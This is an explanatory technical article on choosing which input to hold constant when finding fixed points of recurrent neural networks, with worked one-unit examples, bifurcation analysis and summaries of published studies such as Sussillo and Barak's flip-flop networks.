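# Choosing input conditions for fixed-point analysis of input-driven recurrent networks

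## What is a fixed point when a network keeps receiving input?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. That memory is the hidden state, $h$, a vector with one number for the activity of each unit. At every step the network combines the hidden state from the step before with the current input, $x$, to produce a new hidden state:

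$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The update $F$ contains everything learned in training, mainly the connection weights. A readout, usually a weighted sum of the units, turns the hidden state into an answer. Engineers have used these networks to classify and translate text. Neuroscientists train them on tasks they also give to animals, such as remembering a direction through a delay, and study the trained networks as hypotheses about how brain circuits might perform those tasks.

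Training adjusts $F$ until the network produces the right outputs, but it doesn't show how the network computes them. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2013) proposed studying this by treating the trained network as a dynamical system and looking for its fixed points, the hidden states that the update leaves unchanged. Near a fixed point, even a strongly nonlinear network behaves almost linearly, and linear systems are easy to analyze. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) describe the fixed points as an interpretable skeleton of the dynamics.

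There is a gap in that definition, though. The update takes two arguments, and "unchanged" means nothing until someone specifies the input.

### Holding the input still

A network with a single unit is enough to show the problem. Let its update be $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$. With the input at 0, the only state that stays put is $h = 0$. With the input at 1 it is $h = 2$, since half of 2 plus 1 is 2 again. Now let the input alternate between 0 and 1. The state soon swings between 2/3 and 4/3 and goes on doing so for ever, without coming to rest at 0, at 2 or anywhere else. Each input value has a fixed point; the changing input has none. (The exception would be a state that every input in the sequence happens to leave alone.)

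A system is autonomous if its rule of motion stays the same over time, and nonautonomous if the rule changes. Time-dependent inputs make recurrent networks nonautonomous, as Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) point out in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*. *On the dimension of pullback attractors in recurrent neural networks* (2025) recommends the theory of nonautonomous systems as the best way to understand networks under input, but this theory is harder to use than the autonomous one. Even "attractor" needs a new definition when the equations change over time. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) distinguishes forward attraction (roughly, where states will end up later) from pullback attraction (where they are now if they started long ago). It defines a pullback attractor as a family of sets, one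 per time step, for one particular input sequence.

Most analysts take a shortcut. They pick one input value $x^*$, hold it constant, and study the frozen-input system $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x^*)$, in which the next state depends on the present state alone. This system is autonomous, so it can have fixed points in the ordinary sense:

$$h^* = F(h^*, x^*)$$

The value $x^*$ is the input condition of the analysis. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues start by holding the input constant. They find the fixed points of this frozen system, linearise around them, and then work out how varying inputs deflect the state.

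For some tasks, holding the input constant for the analysis introduces very little error. Laboratory tasks often divide a trial into task periods, such as stimulus, delay and response, during which the inputs stay constant apart from noise. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, which offers simulated datasets for testing models of neural activity, gives these piecewise-constant inputs as the reason fixed-point analysis can follow a network from one period to the next. Driscoll and colleagues likewise treat each period as a separate autonomous system with its own fixed points, which may move as the input changes. When a network reads a film review, however, the word changes at every step, so the network hardly ever runs with a constant input.

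A network with noise in its update also has no true fixed points, as *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) notes. The paper uses "fixed point" to mean the average position of the state once it has settled near an attractor. Driscoll and colleagues train their networks with noise but switch it off for the analysis.

### Expanding around a state and an input

With a fixed point in hand, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces $F$ near the pair $(h^*, x^*)$ by a linear function:

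$$F(h^*+\Delta h,\; x^*+\Delta x) \approx F(h^*,x^*) + J^{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h + J^{\text{inp}}\,\Delta x$$

Here $J^{\text{rec}}$, the recurrent Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the present state. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how much a small change in unit $j$ now changes unit $i$ at the next step. The input Jacobian, $J^{\text{inp}}$, is the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the input, so it measures how strongly each input moves the state. Both matrices depend on the state and input at which the analyst evaluates them. In the one-unit network, $J^{\text{rec}}$ is 0.5 and $J^{\text{inp}}$ is 1.

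Since $F(h^*,x^*) = h^*$, subtracting $h^*$ from both sides leaves a linear system for the distance from the fixed point:

$$\Delta h_t \approx J^{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}}\,\Delta x_t$$

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, use this equation to track the effect of a single word in a network that judges whether a review is favourable. A word that arrives $k$ steps before the end contributes $(J^{\text{rec}})^k J^{\text{inp}}\Delta x$ to the final state, and the contributions of all the words add up. To see how long a contribution lasts, they decompose $J^{\text{rec}}$ into eigenvectors, the directions along which the matrix only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue $\lambda$. After $k$ steps, the part of the contribution along an eigenvector has been multiplied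 by $\lambda^k$. An eigenvalue of 0.5 halves that part at every step, while with an eigenvalue of 0.99 it takes about a hundred steps to fall to about a third.

The choice of $x^*$ determines how the expansion divides the input. The part held constant, $x^*$, shapes the fixed points and the Jacobians, and the rest, $\Delta x_t = x_t - x^*$, enters through the term $J^{\text{inp}}\Delta x_t$. Maheswaranathan and colleagues set $x^*$ to zero, so the whole input enters through this term. Driscoll and colleagues hold the full input of a task period constant, so $\Delta x$ is zero and the term drops out. The two choices agree exactly in a linear network but can give different results in a nonlinear one, because the approximation is good only for small $\Delta x$, and an input strong enough to matter to the task may well be too strong for it.

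### Stable points, saddles, lines and rings

The eigenvalues of the recurrent Jacobian sort the fixed points into kinds. If all of them have magnitude below 1, small disturbances die away and the point is stable. If all have magnitude above 1, the point repels in every direction. A saddle has some of each: it attracts along some directions and repels along others. Sussillo and Barak pay particular attention to saddles with many attracting directions and only one or a few repelling ones, since such a saddle can gather states from a large region and then send them to one of two stable points, depending on the side from which they arrive. (Their networks run in continuous time, where $F$ gives the velocity of the state instead of the next state. A fixed point is then a zero of $F$, and a direction attracts if the real part of its eigenvalue is negative.)

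The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that the linear approximation qualitatively matches the real system near the fixed point, provided that no eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1. This condition matters because a network with good memory needs eigenvalues at or very near 1.

If the one-unit update is instead $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$, the unit keeps a running sum of its input. With the input at 0, every state is a fixed point, and the unit stores whatever total it has reached. This is the smallest case of a line attractor. A line attractor is a line of fixed or slow points that stores a continuous value as a position along it. In a larger network, the line also attracts nearby states from the other directions. A ring attractor is a closed loop of such points, which suits a circular quantity like the direction of a stimulus. Driscoll and colleagues describe their ring attractor as attracting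 in every direction except along the ring, where the state neither contracts nor expands.

If the input of the running sum is held at 0.001 instead of 0, no fixed points remain. The state increases by 0.001 per step, so it drifts by 0.1 over a task of 100 steps, perhaps too little to affect the answer. Every state is now a slow point, one that changes so little per step that it acts as a fixed point over the length of the task. Analysts mostly accept slow points as good enough, and often call both kinds "fixed points". Sussillo and Barak defend this practice on the grounds that few realistic tasks need unlimited memory, and that under noise a very slow point may be indistinguishable from a fixed one. However, linearising at a slow point leaves a constant term, the drift, and they require the linear term to exceed both this drift and the curvature that the expansion ignores. Some region around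 a true fixed point always meets this condition, whereas at a slow point the region is a shell, far enough out for the linear term to exceed the drift and close enough in for it to exceed the curvature.

### Finding the points

Running a network forward under constant input will usually find its stable points, and running it backward finds the ones that repel in every direction. Neither finds saddles. Sussillo and Barak therefore minimise a speed function, which for a network that moves in discrete steps is

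$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert h - F(h, x^*)\rVert^2$$

The function $q$ is zero exactly where the state stands still, whether or not the state would return there after a push. The two-dimensional demonstration has stable points at $(1, \tfrac12)$ and $(-1, -\tfrac12)$ and a saddle at the origin. Simulated trajectories bend away from the saddle towards a stable point, but descent on $q$ from states near the saddle ends at the saddle.

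In outline the search goes like this:

1. Choose $x^*$.
2. Run the network on its task and collect hidden states to start from.
3. Keep the weights and $x^*$ frozen, and adjust each state by gradient descent so that $q$ falls.
4. Keep the states where $q$ has become small enough, remove duplicates, and compute the Jacobian and its eigenvalues at each one.

The search needs many starting states because $q$ can have many minima, and choosing states that the network visits keeps the search close to where the network operates. The number of starting states varies widely between studies. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses 1,000 states sampled during normal behaviour, while Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues use more than 25,000.

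How small $q$ must be is also a convention. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues accept a point when $q$ is below $10^{-8}$, while Driscoll and colleagues report points with $q$ from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-15}$, depending on which dynamics they want to highlight. The thresholds are not comparable across papers, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues divide the squared movement by the number of units, while others divide it by two. In a network of 256 units, dividing by the number of units makes $q$ 128 times smaller for the same movement. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* avoids this problem by requiring speeds orders of magnitude below those of the network's normal behaviour. Descent can also get stuck in a local minimum where $q$ is not zero. Sussillo and Barak call such a point a ghost; trajectories may slow down near it even though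 it is not a fixed point.

Fixed-point software takes the input as an explicit argument. Driscoll and colleagues ran FixedPointFinder, a TensorFlow package, on the inputs of each task period. rnntoolkit, a PyTorch library, has a class of the same name, whose search function takes `initial_states` and `ext_inputs`. The optimiser can change the states but not the inputs or the weights. By default, the search stops after 5,000 iterations even if it hasn't converged, and it returns $q$ with each point, so the user still has to discard the fast points. The equivalent argument in Google's *Source code for renn.rnn.fixed_points* (2020) is `x_star`, described as "Input at which to compute fixed points".

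Some libraries treat a fixed point as a pair of hidden state and input. canns stores the constant input and both Jacobians with each point, and compares state and input together when it removes duplicates, so the same hidden state under two clearly different inputs counts as two fixed points. According to its documentation, mrnntorch's *elman_fp_finder* also uses the inputs when it checks for duplicates. Papers are often less explicit about the input in their notation. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review, writes $q$ as a function of $h$ alone, although $F$ also depends on $x$. This is correct because only $h$ varies during the search, but it makes the input easy to forget.

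### What an analyst can hold constant

The search runs equally well at any $x^*$, including one that the network never receives, so the choice has to come from somewhere else. Sussillo and Barak already made it differently for different tasks in the same paper: they left the input out for a network that stores three bits, and held it on for one that generates sine waves at a frequency set by a constant input. The candidates in published work are these:

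- Zero input. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) sets both the input and the noise to zero before searching.
- The average input. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tried linearising around the average of all their word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, as an alternative to zero.
- The input of one task period. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) studies the delay after a stimulus, when only a constant fixation signal remains on.
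- A context signal with the stimulus off. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* finds a slow point for each context, keeping on the input that tells the network which context applies and leaving out both stimulus inputs.
- One particular token, meaning a word or other unit of text. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, feed in a word such as "not" and examine the state that results.

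A single word differs from the other inputs in this list because Maheswaranathan and Sussillo do not hold it constant. They apply it for one step, starting from a fixed point, and call the resulting state $h^{\text{mod}}$. This state is generally not a fixed point, so they expand in the input alone, around zero input, to approximate how the next word would move the state from there: $h_t - F(h^{\text{mod}}, 0) \approx J^{\text{inp}} x_t$, with the input Jacobian taken at $(h^{\text{mod}}, 0)$. The first word therefore affects the expansion only through $h^{\text{mod}}$.

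## How do fixed points move, appear and vanish as the input changes?

A small change in the input held constant for the analysis usually moves the fixed points slightly. We can calculate how far they move by differentiating the equation that defines a fixed point. For larger changes in input, this calculation can fail because fixed points can also appear and vanish.

### How far a fixed point moves

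Write $h^*(x)$ for the fixed point at input $x$, so that $h^*(x) = F(h^*(x), x)$ over a range of inputs. The input enters the right-hand side twice, once directly and once through the fixed point, so differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives

$$\frac{dh^*}{dx} = J^{\text{rec}}\,\frac{dh^*}{dx} + J^{\text{inp}}$$

and therefore

$$\frac{dh^*}{dx} = (I - J^{\text{rec}})^{-1} J^{\text{inp}}$$

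Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and both Jacobians are evaluated at the fixed point. The last step requires $I - J^{\text{rec}}$ to be invertible, which it is unless the recurrent Jacobian has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. If it is invertible, the implicit function theorem guarantees that each nearby input has exactly one fixed point near the old one, and that this point moves smoothly with the input.

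Work on training networks uses the same formula. *Reviving and Improving Recurrent Back-Propagation* (2018) holds the input constant and varies the weights, and *Learning fixed points of recurrent neural networks by reparameterizing the network model* (Zhu and Rosenbaum, 2023) does the same for networks that model steady neural responses. *Fixed-Point RNNs* (2025) also differentiates with respect to the input. According to *Solve the Loop* (2026), the inverse exists if the update is locally contracting, meaning that it brings nearby states closer together at every step. The update is not contracting near a saddle, but the saddle still moves smoothly as long as none of its eigenvalues is 1.

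If all the eigenvalues have magnitude below 1, the inverse is the sum of a series:

$$\frac{dh^*}{dx} = \left(I + J^{\text{rec}} + (J^{\text{rec}})^2 + \dots\right) J^{\text{inp}}$$

The term $(J^{\text{rec}})^k J^{\text{inp}}$ is the effect that an input still has $k$ steps after it arrives. The same expression describes how the effect of a single word carries through a review. A constant input is like the same word repeated forever, so the fixed point moves by the sum of these effects over all $k$.

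Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the series adds up to $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 2 for an eigenvalue of 0.5, 10 for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. Fixed points with an eigenvalue near 1 therefore move furthest, and a network needs these points for memory. The eigenvalue itself has to be near 1, not just its magnitude. With an eigenvalue of −0.99, the effects last just as long as with 0.99, but they alternate in sign and add up to only about a half. With an eigenvalue of 1.01, the series no longer converges, but the formula still holds and gives −100, so the unstable point moves a long way in the direction opposite to the push.

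The input must also drive the slow direction. If the recurrent Jacobian has a full set of eigenvectors $r_i$, the formula becomes

$$\frac{dh^*}{dx} = \sum_i \frac{r_i\,(\ell_i^{\top} J^{\text{inp}})}{1-\lambda_i}$$

where the $\ell_i$ are the left eigenvectors, which satisfy $\ell_i^{\top} J^{\text{rec}} = \lambda_i \ell_i^{\top}$, scaled so that $\ell_i^{\top} r_i = 1$. The product $\ell_i^{\top} J^{\text{inp}}$ measures how strongly the input drives mode $i$. If it is zero for the slow mode, the fixed point doesn't move along that mode at all, however close to 1 the eigenvalue is.

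The factor $1/(1-\lambda)$ also limits how precisely a search can locate a fixed point. In a single linear unit, a state at distance $d$ from the fixed point moves by $(1-\lambda)d$ per step. A speed threshold of $q < 10^{-8}$ accepts any state that moves by less than about 0.00014 per step. Such a state can be up to about 0.014 from the fixed point if $\lambda$ is 0.99, and up to about 1.4 away if $\lambda$ is 0.9999.

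### One surface, many slices

A network with $n$ units and $m$ inputs has $n$ fixed-point equations, one per unit, and $n + m$ unknowns, the state and the input together. If the equations are independent, they leave $m$ unknowns free, so the solutions form an $m$-dimensional surface called the input-conditioned fixed-point manifold. An ordinary search holds the input at $x^*$ and returns the fixed points in that slice of the manifold.

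The sine-wave network of Sussillo and Barak has a single input, so its manifold is a curve, and the fixed points they found at 51 input values are samples from that curve. At the four lowest frequencies, they also found a second fixed point. Either this second point vanishes between the fourth and fifth input values, or the search missed it at the higher values. The networks of Driscoll and colleagues have 20 inputs, so their manifolds have 20 dimensions. Interpolating between two task inputs samples a path through such a manifold.

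Haschke and Steil (2004), in *Input Space Bifurcation Manifolds of RNNs*, solve the fixed-point equation for the input instead of the state. In their networks every unit has an input of its own, and the update is $h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + u)$, with weight matrix $W$ and input vector $u$. A fixed point $h^*$ then satisfies

$$u = \tanh^{-1}(h^*) - W h^*$$

This equation has exactly one solution $u$ for any state whose activities all lie strictly between −1 and 1. Every such state is therefore a fixed point under some input, so a list of fixed points for such a network is almost uninformative without the input condition.

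Most trained networks have fewer inputs than units, so changing the input can't cancel every possible drift. But a slow point, where the state drifts only slightly per step, becomes a fixed point if a small change in the held input cancels that drift. Sussillo and Barak likewise treat the drift at a slow point as a constant input to the linear system around it.

A constant input can also act as a parameter of the network. A bias is a constant learned in training and added to what a unit receives. In *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Beer (2021) shows that input and bias affect the dynamics of the networks he studies only through their sum, so he combines them into one quantity. Analyzing such a network at a different input is therefore equivalent to analyzing a network with the same weights and different biases.

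### A leaky integrator and a perfect one

The update $h_t = 0.99\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ keeps a running sum that loses 1% of its value at every step. Its fixed points satisfy $h^* = 100x$, so each input has one fixed point, and the manifold is a steep straight line in the plane of input and state. With the input held at 0.1, there is a stable fixed point at 10.

A network that starts at zero approaches its fixed point of 10 slowly. After $t$ steps its state is $10(1 - 0.99^t)$, which is about 1.8 after 20 steps and 6.3 after 100. In a 20-step task it stays far from the fixed point, even though the analyst has held constant exactly the input that the network receives. Zhu and Rosenbaum make the related point that the fixed point approximates the response to a changing stimulus only if the network settles faster than the stimulus changes.

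Including slow points doesn't solve the problem here. Suppose the analyst accepts every state with $q$ below $10^{-3}$, the loosest threshold that Driscoll and colleagues report. At zero input, the accepted states lie between about −4.5 and 4.5. At an input of 0.1, they lie between about 5.5 and 14.5. During the task, the network's state moves from 0 to 1.8, so it stays in the slow region for zero input and never enters the one for 0.1, the input it actually receives. This isn't a general reason to use zero input, because in a longer trial the state would leave the first region and be in the second after 100 steps.

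Replacing 0.99 with 1 gives the perfect running sum again, in which every state is a fixed point at zero input and no state is fixed at any other input. Plotted against the input, its fixed points form a vertical line, and the formula for $dh^*/dx$ fails because it divides by zero. The network's behaviour hardly changes, though. After 20 steps at an input of 0.1, the running sum has reached 2.0 and the leaky integrator 1.8, even though the running sum has no fixed points at this input and the leaky integrator has a stable one at 10.

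A line attractor in a larger network works the same way, except that only some inputs destroy it. Take two units:

$$h^{(1)}_t = h^{(1)}_{t-1} + x^{(1)}_t, \qquad h^{(2)}_t = 0.5\,h^{(2)}_{t-1} + x^{(2)}_t$$

At zero input the fixed points form the line $h^{(2)} = 0$, with any value of $h^{(1)}$. An input of 1 to the second unit moves the line to $h^{(2)} = 2$ and leaves the memory intact. An input of 0.1 to the first unit removes every fixed point, and the state drifts along the line by 0.1 per step.

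When a network's modes aren't orthogonal, the left eigenvector of the slow mode determines which inputs remove the fixed points, and it can differ from the direction of the line. If $0.5\,h^{(2)}_{t-1}$ is added to the first unit's update, the line at zero input stays the same. But an input of 1 to the second unit alone, at right angles to the line, now makes the state drift by 1 per step, because the second unit settles at 2 and feeds half of that into the first. Inputs of 1 and −1 to the two units have a component along the line but cause no drift, and only move the line to $h^{(2)} = -2$. The left eigenvector here is $(1, 1)$, and the fixed points survive only if its dot product with the input is zero.

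In nonlinear networks, even an input that causes no drift in the linear approximation may have some effect along the line. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) argues that an arbitrary perturbation of the equations almost certainly destroys a continuous attractor, and changing the held input perturbs the equations. Some perturbations of the paper's example leave only two stable fixed points. The line usually leaves behind a "ghost" manifold of the same shape, along which the state drifts slowly. An analyst who accepts slow points can therefore still see the line after its fixed points have vanished.

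### Two fixed points that merge

The integrators lose their fixed points only because an eigenvalue is exactly 1 from the start. In a nonlinear network, the input itself can bring an eigenvalue to that value. A single unit in continuous time is enough:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -h + 2\tanh(h) + u$$

The unit excites itself with strength 2 and receives a constant input $u$. It evolves in continuous time, so the critical eigenvalue is 0 instead of 1. Its fixed points satisfy $u = h - 2\tanh(h)$, which is an S-shaped curve in the plane of input and state. The unit has three fixed points when $u$ is near 0 and one when $u$ is strongly positive or negative.

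| Input $u$ | Lower stable point | Unstable point | Upper stable point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.92 | 0 | 1.92 |
| 0.4 | −1.35 | −0.46 | 2.37 |
| 0.5 | −1.10 | −0.67 | 2.47 |
| 0.6 | none | none | 2.58 |

A fixed point moves at the rate $dh^*/du = 1/(1 - 2\,\text{sech}^2 h^*)$. At zero input this is about 1.2 for the two stable points and −1 for the unstable one, so raising the input moves the lower stable point and the unstable point towards each other. The lower point speeds up as the input rises, and its rate is 3.5 at $u = 0.5$. The two meet at $h \approx -0.88$ when $u$ reaches about 0.533, where the rate becomes infinite, and neither exists beyond that input. By symmetry, the upper stable point vanishes in the same way at $u \approx -0.533$.

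This event is a saddle-node bifurcation. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of fixed points. In a saddle-node bifurcation, two fixed points merge and vanish as the input changes in one direction, or appear as a pair as it changes in the other. Extrapolating from zero input does not predict this. At a rate of 1.2, the extrapolation puts the lower point at about −1.2 when the input is 0.6, but there is no fixed point near there.

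*Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) cites an earlier proof that a sigmoid unit has three fixed points if its self-connection is strong enough and its bias lies between two limits, and extends the result to tanh. Between the limits, the state depends on past as well as present input. In the example, if the input rises slowly from −1, the state stays on the lower branch until the input reaches 0.533. If the input falls slowly from 1, the state stays on the upper branch until the input reaches −0.533. Running the unit forward at $u = 0$ from a single starting state would therefore reveal only one of its two stable points.

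Larger networks can also change in other ways. Haschke and Steil list the conditions for bifurcations in discrete-time networks. A saddle-node bifurcation needs an eigenvalue of +1. If an eigenvalue passes through −1, or a complex pair reaches magnitude 1, the fixed point changes stability but does not vanish, and the formula for its movement still works. With one input per unit, the inputs at which any of these bifurcations happens form surfaces with one dimension less than the input space, so a gradual change of input can easily cross one. Haschke and Steil found it infeasible to compute and display these surfaces for networks of more than three units, because the number of branches doubles with every unit added.

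Just above the critical input, the pair of fixed points has vanished, but the example unit still slows down near $h = -0.88$, where they used to be. At $u = 0.54$ it takes roughly 40 time units to get from −1.92 past zero, compared with about 3 at $u = 1$. *Ghosts of bump attractors in stochastic neural fields* (2015) derives the delay for a model of a patch of activity in neural tissue and shows, in agreement with simulations, that it grows as one over the square root of the distance from the bifurcation. A fixed-point search at $u = 0.54$ would return this place as a local minimum of the speed function. If the trial lasts only 20 time units, the network behaves almost as if a fixed point were still there.

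### Four bifurcations in a trained network

Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, followed the fixed points of a 100-unit network that receives two stimuli and reports the sign of whichever one a context signal indicates. They held the context signal on, kept the irrelevant stimulus at 0.036 and varied the relevant one from −0.15 to 0.15. Two stable fixed points, one for each answer, existed throughout this range. Four saddle-node bifurcations occurred between −0.015 and 0.020, of which two each created a pair of fixed points and two each removed a pair.

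At zero stimulus, one of the new points is a stable resting state near the origin, where trials begin. It has disappeared by the time the stimulus reaches 0.036, so an analysis with the stimuli off finds a resting state that is absent while the network makes its decision. Holding the stimulus on instead gives two stable points, one for each answer, with an unstable point between them.

An earlier analysis of this kind of network described a line attractor at zero stimulus, made of slow points. Marraffa and colleagues identify it as the slowest path into the single stable point near the origin. They also show that a similar attracting curve exists at every stimulus value they tested and bends smoothly as the stimulus changes, even while fixed points appear and vanish along it. Each curve is a slice of a two-dimensional surface in the combined space of states and stimulus values. Most states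 on this surface are moving, so it is not the fixed-point manifold. The route a network follows can therefore persist after fixed points on it vanish.

A network's answer can also change without a bifurcation. Marraffa and colleagues held the two stimuli at opposite signs while fading one context signal out and the other in. The number and stability of the fixed points stayed the same, but the unstable point, which separates the states that lead to one answer from those that lead to the other, moved along the curve. Halfway through the change, it passed the starting states near zero, which then led to the opposite answer.

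### A brief pulse and a sustained input

The single unit discussed earlier starts at rest at −1.92 with no input. An input of 0.4 moves the state no further than −1.35, however long it lasts, and the state returns to −1.92 when the input ends. An input of 1 exceeds the critical value, so the lower stable point vanishes and the only fixed point left is at 2.99. If the input stays on, the state settles there. If the input ends after 2 time units, the state has reached only about −0.7 and returns to −1.92. If it ends after 4, the state has passed zero and goes on to 1.92.

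A sustained input must therefore exceed a strength of 0.533 to flip the unit, whereas the effect of a pulse also depends on its duration. A pulse too short for the unit to react adds its strength times its duration to the state, and this product must exceed 1.92 to flip the unit. The fixed point at 2.99 correctly predicts where a sustained input takes the state, but for a pulse it predicts only the direction in which the state moves. The outcome of a pulse depends on which side of the zero-input system's unstable fixed point, at 0, the state is on when the pulse ends.

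Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, draw the same distinction for a one-unit network with a self-weight of 5, whose bias they vary. They studied when a tiny change in a parameter greatly changes the final state, which destabilises training. One cause is a bifurcation, and the other is a state crossing the boundary between two attractors. A bifurcation has no effect on a state heading for an attractor that survives it, and a state can cross the boundary without a bifurcation. In the tanh unit, a state at −0.1 would normally fall to −1.92. An input of 0.2, well below the critical value, moves the unstable point to about −0.21, so the state lies above it and rises. If the state has passed zero when the input ends, it continues to 1.92.

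Sussillo and Barak tested the role of such a boundary in their network that stores three bits. They took a pulse that normally flips one bit and raised its size from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew, the trajectories passed closer and closer to a saddle that the search had found with no input, until the state crossed to the other memory.

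## When does zero input give the right picture?

In the network that stores three bits, a saddle found with zero input determined what an input pulse did. Zero input gives the right picture here because the pulses are short and the gaps between them are long. Between pulses, the input is zero, so the network runs as the frozen-input system at $x^* = 0$. If the network must remember which of two pulses came before a gap, the zero-input system has to keep the two resulting states apart until the gap ends.

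Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero for the two networks that receive simple pulses, because they wanted to know the long-term behaviour. They kept the input on for the sine-wave generator because each input value defines a different dynamical system.

### Memories between pulses

The 3-bit flip-flop task has three input channels and three outputs. Each input is zero except for occasional brief pulses of +1 or −1. Each output must take the sign of the latest pulse on its matching channel and ignore the others, so the network has to distinguish $2^3 = 8$ memories. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units on this task, drove it through all the transitions between memories, and started fixed-point searches from 600 of the states it passed through.

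The searches found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight are stable, one for each memory. Sixteen are saddles with a single repelling direction, and a trajectory that starts just off one of them along that direction ends at a memory. The remaining two repel in four directions and have no obvious use. The memories can be pictured as the corners of a cube, with its 12 edges joining memories that differ by one bit. There are more saddles than edges, and some pairs of memories have more than one saddle between them. The training specified only the outputs, not this arrangement of fixed points.

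The zero-input fixed points explain where the state goes after a pulse, but they don't describe the whole transition from one memory to another. During the pulse, the state also moves in dimensions other than the three that separate the memories, and this part of the path depends on the input.

In the other pulse task, the network receives one-second pulses with random values between −1 and 1, spaced 5 to 30 seconds apart, and must output the average of the last two. It therefore has to store two continuous values, which a handful of separate fixed points can't do. In a trained network of 100 units, Sussillo and Barak found a plane of slow points with $q$ up to $10^{-4}$. At each of them, two modes hardly decay and the other 98 decay quickly.

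The plane contains only two fixed points. One attracts from both directions within the plane, and the other is a saddle. The drift towards and away from them is so slow that showing it took a 1,000-second run, whereas a single trial took about 30 seconds. The network stores two numbers over the length of a trial, but an analyst who kept only the true fixed points would find one stable state and conclude that it stores nothing.

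To test the slow points, Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with the linear system around whichever of 2,000 slow points was nearest. They ran the full network during each one-second pulse, because the input was too strong for the linear approximation, and compared the linear systems with the full network only over the next 20 seconds. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the newest value and 0.074 for moving the previous value into the place of the older one. Values spread evenly between −1 and 1 have a variance of about 0.33, so the linear systems reproduce the storage well and the move less accurately.

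The same reasoning applies to networks that oscillate. The networks in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* produce one of four rhythms, chosen by a pulse on one of four input channels. The paper's search for fixed points at zero input suits this task because the pulses are brief. During training, each pulse lasts 100 steps, and the input is then zero for the remaining 4,400 steps of the interval.

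In one of the 20 trained networks, searches near the average activity during the beta rhythm (14–29 Hz) and during the gamma rhythm (30–50 Hz) found two different fixed points, both unstable and both at zero input. Near one, the state spirals outward at 27.7 Hz, and near the other at 34.4 Hz. With eigenvalue magnitudes of 1.008 and 1.011 per millisecond step, both spirals grow by roughly a third per cycle. When started from the two average states and run without input, the network oscillated at 26.6 and 32.0 Hz. Both rhythms therefore exist at zero input, and the cue pulse only selects between them. If the cue stayed on, the network wouldn't need to hold both rhythms under a single fixed input, as the paper also notes. This network was chosen because largely the same neurons carry both rhythms, so the result may not extend to the other 19.

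### Memory without fixed points

Zero input can be the right condition even when the search finds no fixed points that store the memories. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) trained 64-unit networks on the 3-bit flip-flop and again found eight stable fixed points at the corners of a cube. They then changed the weights in small steps along directions that hardly affect the output, correcting any error after each step.

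After many such steps in random directions, the network still solved the task with accuracy above 0.999, but the eight fixed points had disappeared. Between pulses, the state kept moving within one of eight separate regions. It moved mainly in directions that the readout ignores, so the output stayed constant. The zero-input system still stores the eight memories. Minimising $q$ no longer finds them, but running the network without input and recording its output would.

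Huang and colleagues also chose some of the changes to make the network as different as possible from the original. One of the resulting networks lost its memories gradually when the gaps between pulses were longer than usual. Another recovered less well when they disturbed its hidden state. The zero-input system's memory therefore has to be judged over gaps as long as those in the task.

### Waiting for an odour or a reward

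In the pulse tasks, the argument for zero input comes from the timing of the inputs. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, derive it from what an ideal observer would infer. They trained networks to predict future reward in simulations of experiments on mice. At each 200-millisecond step, a network receives one number for an odour and one for a reward. After more than 10 steps, an odour appears for one step, and a reward follows 6 to 14 steps later. The reward always comes in one version of the task and is missing on 10% of trials in the other.

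An ideal observer would track a belief, the probability of each hidden state of the task, such as waiting for an odour or waiting for a reward. An odour or a reward always changes this belief, so it can stay fixed only under the null observation, [0, 0], when neither arrives. Hennig and colleagues searched for the fixed points of their networks under the same input. A network might also have a fixed point under a permanent odour, but no trial contains such an odour.

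They took 20 states that followed an odour or a reward and ran the network forward from each under the null observation until its state stopped changing. This method finds only stable fixed points. Of the 24 networks with 50 units, 22 had a single fixed point, which corresponds to waiting for the next odour. The other two also had a fixed point that corresponds to waiting for the reward. Both had learned the version of the task in which the reward always comes. In that version, the ideal belief is undefined after the last possible reward time, so training doesn't determine what the network should do from then on.

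A null observation can still be informative. When rewards are sometimes missing, each step without one after an odour makes it more likely that none is coming. Networks trained on this version of the task mostly returned to the fixed point soon after step 14, the last step at which a reward could arrive. Every network trained with guaranteed rewards took longer to return than any of those networks. Nearly all the networks have the same single fixed point, so the two versions differ mainly in how the state moves under the null observation.

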